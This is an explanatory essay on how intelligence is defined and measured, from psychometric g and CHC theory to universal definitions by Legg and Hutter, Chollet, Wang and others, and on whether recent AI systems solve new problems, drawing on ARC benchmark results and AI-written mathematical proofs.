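The percentage depends on the number of tests and how closely they are related. For p tests that all correlate at r, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (p − 1)r, so ten tests that correlate at 0.5 give 5.5, or 55% of the variance. Jensen also warns that a first component includes some of what is unique to each test, which inflates the percentage. If a single factor produces the correlations, the correlation between two tests is the product of their correlations with the factor. Each of the ten tests would then correlate with the factor at √0.5, or about 0.71, and the factor would account for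 50% of the variance rather than 55%.

Jensen reports that g accounts for about 30% of the variance in subtest scores on the Wechsler scale, a widely used IQ test for adults. Narrower verbal, spatial and memory factors account for another 16%. About 40% is specific to single subtests, and about 10% is measurement error. So g is the largest factor the subtests share, but most of the variance in their scores comes from other sources.

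### The same correlations without a common cause

The calculation above establishes a statistical summary of the correlations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) calls this summary "psychometric g" and separates it from "psychological g", a single capacity that causes the correlations. A natural explanation for the correlations is that people differ in one such capacity, which every test draws on, but the calculation does not establish this.

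The same numbers can easily arise without a common cause. Suppose test A requires memory and vocabulary, test B vocabulary and spatial skill, and test C spatial skill and memory. The three skills are unrelated and equally variable, and each score is the sum of two of them. Any two tests share one skill, so they correlate at 0.5. The first component again accounts for 67% of the variance, although no skill contributes to all three tests.

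**Sampling theory.** In 1916, Godfrey Thomson proposed that the mind has a great many small, independent elements and that each test draws on a sample of them. If there are 1,000 elements and each test uses a random half, any two tests share about 250 of their 500 elements and correlate at about 0.5. A defender of g could reply that the overall quality of a person's elements is itself a general trait, but that trait would be a total, like a country's national income, and not a mechanism. The theory is hard to test because nobody has identified the elements.

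**Mutualism.** Han van der Maas and colleagues suggested in 2006 that abilities help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary learns more from lessons in reasoning, and a child who reasons well can work out the meaning of more new words. In a simple version of their model, each ability eventually reaches the level

xᵢ = Kᵢ + M Σ xⱼ

where Kᵢ is the level that ability i would reach alone, the sum covers all the other abilities, and M is how much they help. Suppose there are three abilities, and the levels they would reach alone are unrelated and equally variable. If M is 0.2, the abilities still end up correlating at 0.5.

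In 2016 Kristóf Kovács and Andrew Conway proposed **process overlap theory**, which holds that every test requires some processes specific to its material, such as words or shapes, and some general ones, such as controlling attention. The general processes act as a bottleneck, so someone who loses track of the instructions may fail a verbal problem and a spatial one for the same reason. Of the three theories, this one comes closest to proposing a common cause, but it involves several general processes, and none of them is g.

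Researchers cannot use the positive manifold to choose between these explanations, because all of them predict it. Krakauer cites a finding that estimates of g from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95. That makes g a very stable summary, but sampling theory also predicts this correlation, since two large and varied sets of tests would draw on almost the same elements. Researchers need other kinds of evidence, such as how one ability affects another as children develop. Serpico (2025) notes in the encyclopedia entry *Intelligence* that the status of g is still disputed.

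### Differences between people

Even if g had a single cause, it would not describe how anyone thinks. Jensen suspected that g reflects the speed or efficiency of the brain, but he insisted that it is not a mental process. He gave the example of a person throwing darts who at first hits the bull's-eye once in ten throws and, after fifty throws, hits it nine times in ten. An observer can study this process, learning, in one person. Suppose a second person takes 200 throws to become as good. If the first person also learns faster on many other tasks, and the pattern holds for other people, the observer has found a factor, which could not be found by studying one person alone.

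An ability everyone has to the same degree therefore contributes nothing to g, however much thinking depends on it. Nearly all adults know that a cup will fall if someone pushes it off a table, so a question about this would hardly affect the differences between their scores. A machine might not know it. A definition of intelligence based only on g would leave out much of what people have in common. Jensen would reserve "intelligence" for the functions that members of a species share, such as perception, learning, memory and problem-solving. In that sense, all people without damage to the nervous system have the same intelligence.

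Nor can anyone calculate g from a single system's scores, so researchers looking for a general factor in AI need results from many systems.

Gignac and Szodorai describe a 2020 study in which Florian Schmiedek and colleagues looked for something like g within individuals. In the study, 101 people took nine tests on 100 occasions over six months. When a person's working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a short time) was better than usual, their memory for recently learned material tended to be better too. This link was weaker than the one found when comparing different people. The result suggests that something affects several of a person's abilities at once, but it could be sleep or mood, which may not explain why one person usually scores higher than another.

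### A map of human abilities

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, arranges human abilities in three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as memory span, which is the number of items a person can repeat after hearing them once. The middle level contains broad abilities, and g is at the top. The theory draws on Carroll's 1993 book, in which he re-analysed more than 460 sets of test results.

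| Broad ability | Examples of narrow abilities |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | finding a rule from examples, reasoning in steps |
| Comprehension-knowledge | vocabulary, general information |
| Visual processing | picturing how an object looks when turned |
| Short-term memory | memory span, working memory |
| Processing speed | comparing symbols quickly |
| Auditory processing | telling speech sounds apart |

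Gignac and Szodorai's version adds four broad abilities: quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, knowledge of particular subjects, and speed of decision and reaction. Jensen counted only six to eight in all. Horn rejected the top level because he thought the broad abilities were too different to have one source.

CHC theory comes closest to specifying which abilities count as intelligence and how they are related. But it groups narrow abilities together mainly because people who are good at one tend to be good at the others, and those abilities may not be correlated in machines.

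### How a mind carries out a task

Research on intelligence is about what makes people different, as Wilhelm and Schroeders explain in *Intelligence*, a textbook chapter, whereas most cognitive psychology looks for principles that hold for everyone. Cognitive science, which combines psychology with neuroscience, linguistics and computer science, mostly takes the second approach. Its best-known framework comes from the British neuroscientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) distinguishes three levels at which one can describe any system that processes information. A typical test question, to continue the series 2, 5, 11, 23, can illustrate them:

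- The computational level is about what problem the system solves and why. Here it has to find a rule that produces the numbers and apply it once more.
- The algorithmic level is about how the system represents the problem and what steps it takes. One person may double each number and add one. Another may notice that the gaps of 3, 6 and 12 keep doubling.
- The implementation level is about the physical parts that carry out the steps, such as neurons or computer chips.

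Both people answer 47 and get the same mark. A cognitive scientist would want to know which method each used, and might find out by timing them or by giving them a series on which the two methods lead to different mistakes.

Marr's levels help sort out disputes about whether machines are intelligent. McCarthy's 2007 standard, the ability to do certain things, belongs to the computational level. Block's objection to the lookup table is about the algorithmic level, since the table gives sensible answers by the wrong method. Many differences between artificial units and neurons belong to the implementation level. So someone can consistently call a network intelligent while denying that it is built like a brain.

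In 1957 the psychologist Lee Cronbach called for combining the study of differences between people with the study of mental processes, and some researchers have tried. In one such experiment, people see two lines for a fraction of a second and say which is longer. Sternberg and Kaufman report that the viewing time people need correlates with IQ at about 0.4. Viewing time therefore accounts for only about 16% of the variance in IQ.

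The study of individual differences could provide methods for checking what a test measures and evidence of how well success on one task predicts success on another. Cognitive science could describe a task and the ways of solving it in the same terms for a person, an animal or a machine. But it has no agreed scale, so knowing that two systems solve a series problem by different methods does not show which is more intelligent. A definition that covers people and machines would need a description of the ability at Marr's computational level and tests that are valid for both.

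### The link to eugenics

Some critics think nobody should borrow the psychologists' concept. In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that intelligence testing continued an older effort to present social and racial hierarchies as facts of nature. Francis Galton, a pioneer of measuring mental differences, also coined the word "eugenics" for the idea of improving a population by influencing who has children. Terman, who produced a leading American IQ test, supported eugenics. Some contemporaries objected to the testers' claims about heredity. In *The Future For The Tests* (1922), Lippmann asked how the testers could claim to measure what children had inherited when their observations began at age four.

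Gould also objected to g itself. He accused psychologists of reifying it, which means treating an abstraction as a real thing in the head. And he pointed out that some ways of analysing the same correlations produce several separate factors and no g.

Jensen answered that a factor is a hypothetical variable, like gravity, and that scientists can study such a construct without imagining it as an object. He added that a method that hides g only spreads it among the other factors, because the tests still correlate. The mathematics also does not produce a general factor from every set of data, since personality questionnaires do not yield one. These replies show that the correlations are real, but they do not prove that g causes them, and Thomson's theory supports Gould on that point.

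Psychologists also deny that the tests are biased. The statement with 52 signatures says that IQ scores predict equally well for all native-born, English-speaking Americans, regardless of race and social class. But if a disadvantage lowered both the test scores and the school marks of one group, a test could predict marks equally well for that group and another, and still measure the disadvantaged group's intelligence badly.

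It is also true, as people often reply, that the history of an idea does not determine whether it is correct. But the connection with race science continued after the early testers. In 1969 Jensen argued that genes probably contribute to the average difference in IQ between Black and white Americans. The 52 signatories included J. Philippe Rushton and Richard Lynn, who both promoted theories of inherited racial differences in intelligence. Neisser and colleagues examined the genetic explanation for the task force and found that the little direct evidence available did not support it.

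Someone who rejects these racial theories can still use the positive manifold and the idea of construct validity, since neither depends on them. The word "intelligence" is harder to separate from its past. Linn (1989) observes in *Intelligence* that intelligence is both a scientific and a folk concept, and that in popular use the word suggests something inherited and unchangeable. This is false of an AI system, whose abilities can change with further training.

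## Which definitions of intelligence are meant to cover both people and machines?

Most of the evidence behind psychologists' definitions comes from differences between people, so it has limited use for judging a machine. Some researchers have tried to write definitions that cover both people and machines from the start. These definitions conflict, and choosing between them requires some idea of what makes a definition good.

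### What a good definition has to do

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced a similar problem with "probability", which his contemporaries defined in incompatible ways. In a 1950 book he called the task explication, the replacement of a vague everyday concept with a more exact one. Because the everyday concept has no sharp boundary, he thought it made no sense to ask whether a replacement was right. One can only ask whether it is more satisfactory than another, and he gave four criteria:

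- closeness to ordinary use, so that people can apply the new concept in most cases where they applied the old one
- exactness, so that the rules for using it are clear and connect it to other scientific concepts
- fruitfulness, meaning that it helps scientists to state general laws
- simplicity, as far as the other three allow

Carnap allowed large departures from ordinary use if they made a concept more fruitful. For example, people once counted whales as fish, but zoologists now use a narrower concept of fish that excludes whales.

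In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) applied the criteria to intelligence. A definition close to ordinary use must count an average person as intelligent. It should also allow for intelligent animals and machines, but exclude an ordinary sorting program. An exact definition must avoid words such as "thinking" and "mind", which are just as hard to define. A fruitful definition should specify which features of human intelligence a machine needs and which researchers can ignore.

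*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) uses the same criteria to compare six definitions. Joseph Chen of the University of Tokyo, who is not the Chen who co-wrote the Nature article, points out that Carnap distinguished concepts that classify things, concepts that rank them and concepts that measure them. To compare AI systems with people, a definition of intelligence must at least rank them.

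Carnap also found that the rival definitions of probability were about two different things, how strongly evidence supports a claim and how often something happens in the long run. "Intelligence" may also refer to two things, how quickly someone learns and how much they can already do. A young child learns quickly but can do much less than an adult, and people disagree about which of them is more intelligent.

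### Reward in every possible environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) give the most mathematical of the definitions. After surveying about 70 earlier definitions, they settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this exact, they describe every task as an exchange in which the agent sends actions to its environment and receives observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a reward for each correct guess. It should always guess one if the coins are fair, but a good agent will notice if they are not.

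The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, stands for the intelligence of the agent π. The sum covers every environment μ that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

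There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. For example, someone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will answer 10. A complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but test-makers would mark 58 wrong.

Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 2 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32.

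| Agent | Reward in the simple environment | Reward in the complex environment | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.225 + 0.003 = 0.228 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.125 + 0.031 = 0.156 |

Agent A counts as more intelligent, even though agent B has the higher plain average (0.75 against 0.5). B's perfect result in the complex environment adds only 0.031 to its intelligence score. B would have to score about 0.79 in the simple environment to match A.

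Simple environments dominate the full measure in the same way. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) reports a recurrent criticism that the formula weights environments by this distribution and has no actual measure of difficulty. Legg and Hutter kept complexity and difficulty apart because a very complicated environment can still be easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. But this doesn't bring their measure much closer to the ordinary use of "intelligence", since people usually take success on a hard problem as better evidence of intelligence than success on a trivial one.

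Nobody can calculate the score, because confirming an environment's complexity would require ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs never stop running, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives this obstacle, known as the halting problem, as the reason the measure is incomputable. Researchers can still estimate a score by testing an agent on a sample of environments. Legg and Joel Veness tried this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which describes the original measure as a theoretical definition unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

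Even if the calculation were possible, the score would depend on the choice of a reference machine, the theory's equivalent of the language in which a program is written. Changing the machine changes any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. That hardly matters for a very long program, but in this formula each bit doubles or halves a weight. If another machine gave the first environment above a complexity of 5 and the second a complexity of 2, agent A would score 0.053 and agent B 0.266.

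Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could change the order of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved how large the effect can be. For example, an environment can give normal rewards as long as the agent does nothing, and zero for ever after it does anything else. On a reference machine that gives this environment enough weight, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest score that any agent can get. The same is true of any other behaviour that a computer could produce. AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition gets the top score on its own reference machine, can come close to the bottom on another.

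Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural, so there is no neutral choice of machine on which to base the measure. The measure is mathematically exact and simple, and it has been useful in the theory of ideal agents, but nobody can use it to determine whether a particular LLM is more intelligent than a particular person.

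### Efficiency in learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to measuring intelligence by skill. Developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a given task by building in knowledge of it or supplying unlimited practice, and the system may be useless for anything else. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how hard it was to generalise from that experience to new situations.

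Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and learn to solve 80% of a set of unfamiliar puzzles, the first from ten examples and the second from a thousand. They would get the same score on a benchmark, but by Chollet's definition the first is more intelligent. The comparison would be unfair if the first system's developers had built in the rules of the puzzles.

Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible minds. He argues that human intelligence is itself specialised. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map but bad at finding the longest, and they can hardly reason about shapes in four dimensions. He concludes that researchers can measure intelligence only over a stated range of tasks, and that the only range they can assess at present is the tasks that matter to people. This avoids an arbitrary reference machine,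 but someone still has to decide which human tasks to include.

A fair test would give people and machines the same starting knowledge. Chollet proposes the knowledge that some developmental psychologists think infants are born with:

- objects hold together and continue to exist
- some things act in pursuit of goals
- small numbers can be compared and added
- space has distances, directions, insides and outsides

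Chollet's test would exclude words, arrows and games such as chess, because people learn these. The definition has already led to a benchmark, ARC, which he built on this plan. But psychologists have not settled what infants know, and the exact version of the definition measures prior knowledge in bits, using the same branch of mathematics as Kolmogorov complexity. In practice, nobody can make that measurement for an adult or an LLM.

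The definition is also narrower than the ordinary meaning of intelligence. A character in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" comes down to it. Chen objects that children learn some things more efficiently than adults, so the definition implies that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Chollet can reply that his definition separates intelligence from the knowledge and skill it produces, and that adults mostly have more knowledge and skill. Separating them is defensible, but it means taking one side in the disagreement about whether the child or the adult is more intelligent. Chen also says that the definition assumes unlimited data, but this is a misreading, because Chollet rates a system lower the more experience it needs.

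### Adapting without enough knowledge or time

Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Knowledge is insufficient when nothing a system has learned settles what it should do next, and resources are insufficient when it lacks the time or memory to consider every possibility. People are in this position nearly all the time. A sorting program is not, because its instructions cover every list it will receive, and neither is Block's lookup table, which has a reply ready for anything the interrogator might type.

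The definition is short, and many specialists agree with it. Chen cites a survey by Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis in which 56% of respondents agreed with it, the highest share for any of the nine definitions in the survey.

Legg and Hutter considered an earlier version of Wang's definition and thought its condition about resources was either unnecessary or wrong. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. This is a good objection to rating a system as more intelligent for using fewer resources, but Wang's definition only requires the system to cope with limited resources. Their other example is harder to answer. If someone invented a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to say that the resulting machines lacked intelligence just because they were never short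 of resources. Someone who agrees with Block might still say that a machine lacked intelligence if it merely tried every possible answer.

Gignac and Szodorai like the phrase "insufficient knowledge" because it implies that nobody trained the system on the problem, but they find "adaptation" too broad. Chen agrees that it is too broad and gives the example of tardigrades, tiny animals that survive freezing. That example confuses evolution with learning, since an individual tardigrade inherits its tolerance of cold rather than learning it. Bacteria are a better counterexample because a single bacterium responds to changes in its surroundings.

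Wang accepts that intelligence is a matter of degree, but the short definition also has no unit or scale for ranking two systems that both adapt. According to Chen, Wang treats adaptation as more about effort than outcome. Crosby and Shevlin's reply to Wang, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would better fit how people talk about animals and human experts. If success didn't count at all, a player who revised their strategy after every game and always lost could count as highly intelligent.

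### Reaching a new goal

The fourth definition comes from psychology. Gignac and Szodorai define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal through perception and thought. They define artificial intelligence the same way, but with an artificial system instead of a person and "computational algorithms" instead of perception and thought.

"Maximal" distinguishes what people can do from what they usually do. Gignac and Szodorai report a correlation of only about 0.45 between people's intelligence and how much they typically engage in intellectual activity. "Novel" distinguishes intelligence from achievement and expertise, which come from teaching and practice.

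They add an operational version, which describes how to measure the capacity. The test-taker must complete a novel, standardised task with "veridical scoring". A task is standardised if everyone gets the same instructions and procedure. Scoring is veridical if it follows objective criteria that experts agree on. Ideally, test-takers do not know beforehand what type of question to expect.

Gignac and Szodorai use this definition to criticise the others. They object that learning, which Chollet concentrates on, is only one part of human intelligence, and that it can be hard to tell whether a system has generalised. They also object that Legg and Hutter do not require goals to be new and do not mention maximal capacity or the processes that produce the behaviour. The point about new goals is the strongest, since an agent could do well in many environments because someone had prepared it for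 each one. A definition should distinguish that agent from one that had worked out what to do.

The point about processes is weaker. "Computational algorithms" covers everything a computer does, including looking up an answer in Block's table, so the phrase excludes no program. Because the two versions refer to different processes, a critic could say they define two kinds of intelligence. They are similar enough to compare only if the capacity to reach new goals is what matters.

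Of the four definitions, this one comes closest to being usable for both people and machines, but its key terms are harder to apply than they look. To illustrate veridical scoring, Gignac and Szodorai describe a multiple-choice question on the meaning of "ambiguous". A person usually can't work out what a word means without having met it before, so the question largely tests what someone has learned. An LLM's developers may not know whether its training text contained a similar problem. "Maximal" is also hard to interpret for a machine. A person has one brain and a limited attention span, whereas a developer can often improve a system's score by paying for more computation, and the definition sets no limit on this.

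### A chess engine and a beginner

Suppose a strong chess engine, a program that plays only chess and no longer learns, faces a person who learned the rules an hour ago. The engine will win every game.

| Definition | The chess engine | The beginner |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Excels in one complex environment and fails in the rest, so its total is very low | Plays chess badly but copes with many simple environments, so the total is probably higher |
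| Chollet | Has a skill but acquires no new ones, so only whatever produced it could be intelligent | Has acquired some skill from very little practice |
| Wang | Has limited time for each move but does not adapt | Adapts after each defeat, with little knowledge and limited time |
| Gignac and Szodorai | Wins at a task its makers prepared it for, which is achievement | Faces a new goal, so the first games are some evidence of intelligence |

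All four favour the beginner, but for different reasons. Legg and Hutter discuss this case with Deep Blue as the engine. If describing chess took 1,000 bits, chess would have a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, so perfect play would add almost nothing to the total. They rank Deep Blue below a very simple program that records which actions earned rewards and usually repeats the best one. This ranking depends on the reference machine, though, and Leike and Hutter's proof implies that the engine would come close to the top on at least one such machine.

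The definitions disagree more if the engine is a neural network that starts with only the rules and learns by playing millions of games against itself. Chollet treats the finished network as a "skill program", the product of an intelligent system, and would assess the training procedure instead. Starting with little knowledge of chess counts in that procedure's favour, but it needed far more games than a person could play in a lifetime. By Wang's definition, the system shows some intelligence while training and loses it when the developers fix the weights. For Gignac and Szodorai, chess was a new goal at the start of training and a practised one by the end. Legg and Hutter's score for the finished network would hardly change, because it still plays only chess.

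If the organisers changed a rule just before the game, so that knights moved three squares in a straight line, the beginner would need a sentence of explanation, while an engine with the old rules built in would need a programmer to change it. Legg and Hutter make the same comparison between Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov, the world champion it beat, who would still have been a formidable player under new rules. Changing the rule tests all four definitions at once and is a simple way to find out whether a winning system's ability extends beyond the games it knows.

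### Prediction and benefit

Chen compares six possible definitions of intelligence and reaches a different conclusion. The six are IQ scores, solving complex problems, maximising reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently and predicting accurately. Chen finds prediction the most promising because predictions are fairly easy to check and many other abilities depend on prediction. But defining intelligence as prediction alone would make a weather-forecasting system intelligent. It would also leave out action, since two people may both expect rain but only one may take an umbrella.

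Chen defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". In one example, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One cuts down on olive oil until the price falls, while the other reserves olive presses cheaply and rents them out at a profit when demand is high. They predicted equally well, but the second benefited more from the prediction. Chen suggests testing people and machines in the same simulated world, for example by asking them when to bring in the laundry and measuring how wet it is.

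The chess match is a problem for this definition. Chen uses skilled chess players as an example of intelligence because they predict where a move will lead and choose one that gives them an advantage. The engine does this far better than the beginner. Chen also says a system becomes more intelligent when its predictions improve, even if they improve in only one subject. By that standard, the engine is more intelligent than the beginner at chess, and the definition doesn't specify how much the engine's failure at everything else should count.

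Chen could reply that the engine does not benefit from winning. Gignac and Szodorai note that a chess program's goal comes from its programmers and is not something the program wants. But if a benefit has to be good for the system itself, a machine without interests could never be intelligent, however well it solved problems. Chen argues that today's widely used AI agents are not intelligent because they see no benefit for themselves and predict only in reaction to an input. The point about prediction fits a simple image classifier much better than an LLM agent that plans a long task and revises the plan when a step fails. The point about benefit replaces a question about ability with one about whether machines have interests, so the definition is less exact than it looks.

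Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, proposes another universal definition, the ability to produce new examples of a concept after seeing some. Ng thinks that Legg and Hutter's definition is hard to apply to a program that generates images, which has no obvious environment or reward. Ng's definition handles that case easily, but it allows a system that relies on memorised answers to count as intelligent, so Block's table would probably qualify. Intelligence in this sense is also specific to a concept. If a machine translates more accurately than a person, Ng calls it more intelligent at translation, and the same reasoning would make the engine more intelligent at chess.

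These disagreements resemble the one Carnap found over probability. Ng, and Chen in the chess example, describe how well a system performs in some area now. Chollet, Wang, and Gignac and Szodorai describe how well it copes when its existing knowledge isn't enough. In people the two tend to go together, because a person has to learn to become a strong chess player. Engineers can build a system that performs well in an area but can't cope beyond what it knows, so using one word for both abilities is much more likely to cause confusion about machines than about people.

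## Do current systems solve new problems or repeat what they were trained on?

In early 2024 Gignac and Szodorai applied their definition to the AI systems of the day and concluded that these had shown achievement, and perhaps expertise in some cases, but far less evidence of intelligence. Developers often train a system on the kinds of problem they later use to test it, and Gignac and Szodorai do not count success on practised problems as intelligence. Since then AI systems have won games that came without instructions and proved famous mathematical conjectures, so their conclusion may be out of date.

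### Practice without transfer

Achievement is what someone can do in a particular field because of teaching or practice. Candidates for a medical licensing exam have studied the material, so the exam measures achievement. Expertise is exceptional performance that comes from very long practice. Gignac and Szodorai contrast both with a popular saying, often credited to the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is what people use when they don't know what to do.

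Their clearest example is memory for digits. A typical adult can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Two college students, DD and SF, practised for about 250 hours and reached 68 and 82. After another 350 hours, DD reached 106. This kind of training does almost nothing for other abilities, though a psychologist who saw only these scores would have credited both students with astonishing memories. In a later experiment, people who trained on digits got no better at remembering letters, and those who practised with digits on a screen did not even improve at remembering digits they heard.

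Much less practice can also distort a score. Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a respected test of reasoning, has 36 puzzles in which people work out the rules behind a pattern of shapes and choose the missing piece. In one study, people took the test three times, about 45 days apart, and on average solved two more puzzles each time. Another study, which tracked eye movements, suggests that such gains come mostly from better test-taking strategy rather than better reasoning.

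For this reason, publishers restrict access to many intelligence tests. AI researchers have often done the opposite. Gignac and Szodorai cite a 2022 review by Małkiński and Mańdziuk of programs that solve Raven-style puzzles. The reviewers thought the 60 puzzles in the standard Raven test were too few to train a program on. A program that does well after practising on a much larger set is in the same position as DD. Its score is real, but it doesn't show what the program could do with a different kind of puzzle.

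### Contamination

Developers may unintentionally train an LLM on a test's questions and answers, or close variants of them, because somebody posted them online. Researchers call this contamination. Mitchell writes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that it seems to happen rather frequently.

A model can also score better on a test because its training text contained similar questions. Suppose a test asks when two trains will meet if they start 300 kilometres apart and travel towards each other at 70 and 80 kilometres an hour. The training text may not include a problem with those numbers, but it probably contains worked solutions to many similar ones. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist, uses the term "approximate retrieval" for piecing together an answer from similar cases without having the general ability that the test is supposed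 to measure.

Approximate retrieval is hard to distinguish from ordinary competence. A student who has learned a method for solving word problems about trains also reuses old solutions, and teachers accept this. The difference appears when someone changes the problem so that the method no longer works.

Martha Lewis and Mitchell did this with analogies between strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to? Most people replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet and answer pqrt. A 2023 study had found that GPT-3, an early LLM, beat people on three sets of analogy problems and came close on a fourth. Lewis and Mitchell gave letter-string problems to GPT-3 and some later GPT models, but with invented alphabets. Some of these alphabets had a few letters out of order, and others used symbols such as % and & in place of letters. If the alphabet runs p, q, r,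 s, v, t, u, for example, pqrs changes to pqrv.

People solved the altered problems about as well as the originals, while the models did substantially worse. Lewis and Mitchell found the same pattern in most cases when they altered problems about number grids and stories. So part of GPT-3's success depended on familiar material. But the models they tested are now several generations old, so those failures are a poor guide to what an LLM can do in late 2026. The later results on Chollet's benchmark, ARC, are a better guide.

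### Puzzles with hidden rules

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the original version, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, such as "keep only what is inside the largest rectangle". The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet made 1,000 of these puzzles and kept 200 of them secret. Soon after the 2024 contest, OpenAI's o3 solved 87.5% of another 100, which Chollet had designed for testing commercial models. (On a simpler set called ConceptARC, o3 sometimes reached the right answer through a rule the makers had not intended.)

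ARC-AGI-2 has puzzles of the same type. The winning score in its annual contest rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, as Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to try things and watch what happens. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, describes how one of the strongest public LLMs did in September.

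| Test | System | Score | Cost or conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 | 87.5% | close to $5,000 a puzzle | Mitchell |
| ARC-AGI-2 | winner of the 2026 contest | 91.25% | offline | Faisal |
| ARC-AGI-3 | winner of the 2026 contest | 72.56% | offline | Faisal |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% | about $26,000 for the whole test | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter | 99.9% | about $19,000 for the whole test | ARC Prize |

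The contest entries could not look anything up online, and the puzzles that decided the result were secret. Frieder (2026) describes one strong entry in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*. For ARC-AGI-2, several LLM agents separately write small programs that might turn the first grid into the second, and test them on the examples. Another stage inspects and revises their solutions. For ARC-AGI-3, each agent tests a guess about the rules with a few moves, then records in a file which rules it has confirmed and which guesses it has ruled out. Frieder did not train the model on the test games. The entry had no stored answers to retrieve, and retrieving one would not involve any of these steps.

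GPT-6 Astra's two scores are harder to interpret. With the standard harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions, Astra could carry forward only the notes it saved. The provider adapter also preserved Astra's earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the gap to this software. That explanation is fair, but the adapter, as ARC Prize describes it, supplies memory and no hints about the games. A person who could remember their own reasoning would also do better than one who had to rely on notes.

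Gignac and Szodorai's definition could support either score. The phrase "maximal capacity" favours 99.9%. But they also require a standardised test and complain that developers choose different test conditions, both of which favour 62.7%. Even the lower score is hard to explain as recall.

The games were new to Astra in that it had to discover their rules, but the type of test was public. Anyone can play sample games on ARC Prize's website, and a developer can train a model on similar ones. The test therefore falls short of Gignac and Szodorai's ideal of an unexpected type of question, as any widely publicised benchmark eventually will.

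Gary Marcus called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but did not accept it as proof of AGI. He wanted to know how robust the ability was, and expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives some support for that expectation. Hong tested six models on actual work tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Skill at working out an unfamiliar game evidently does not guarantee good work in an ordinary job. But an intelligent newcomer to a job may also fall short of an experienced employee, so Hong's result is weak evidence about intelligence.

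### Proofs that nobody had written

Open problems in mathematics avoid the worst kind of contamination, because a model can't have memorised a proof that did not exist. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the blogger djbinder, reports that Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, with the company's internal Claude models. The hypothesis concerns a function that determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and places all of the function's zeros whose position was in doubt on a single line.

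Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how hard certain calculations are. For a square table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas look similar, but there are fast methods for calculating the determinant of a large table and none for the permanent. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications the permanent requires grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

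Alpöge's part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes it hard to know how much credit the models deserve for it. This doubt applies less to a larger set of results that OpenAI released in October 2026. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published papers on 372 of them. OpenAI counts 63% of these as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. An average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

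Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, which the model might have found by searching through examples until one broke a conjecture. Most of the others are general proofs. For 42% of the problems, OpenAI also supplied a complete proof that the program Lean can check.

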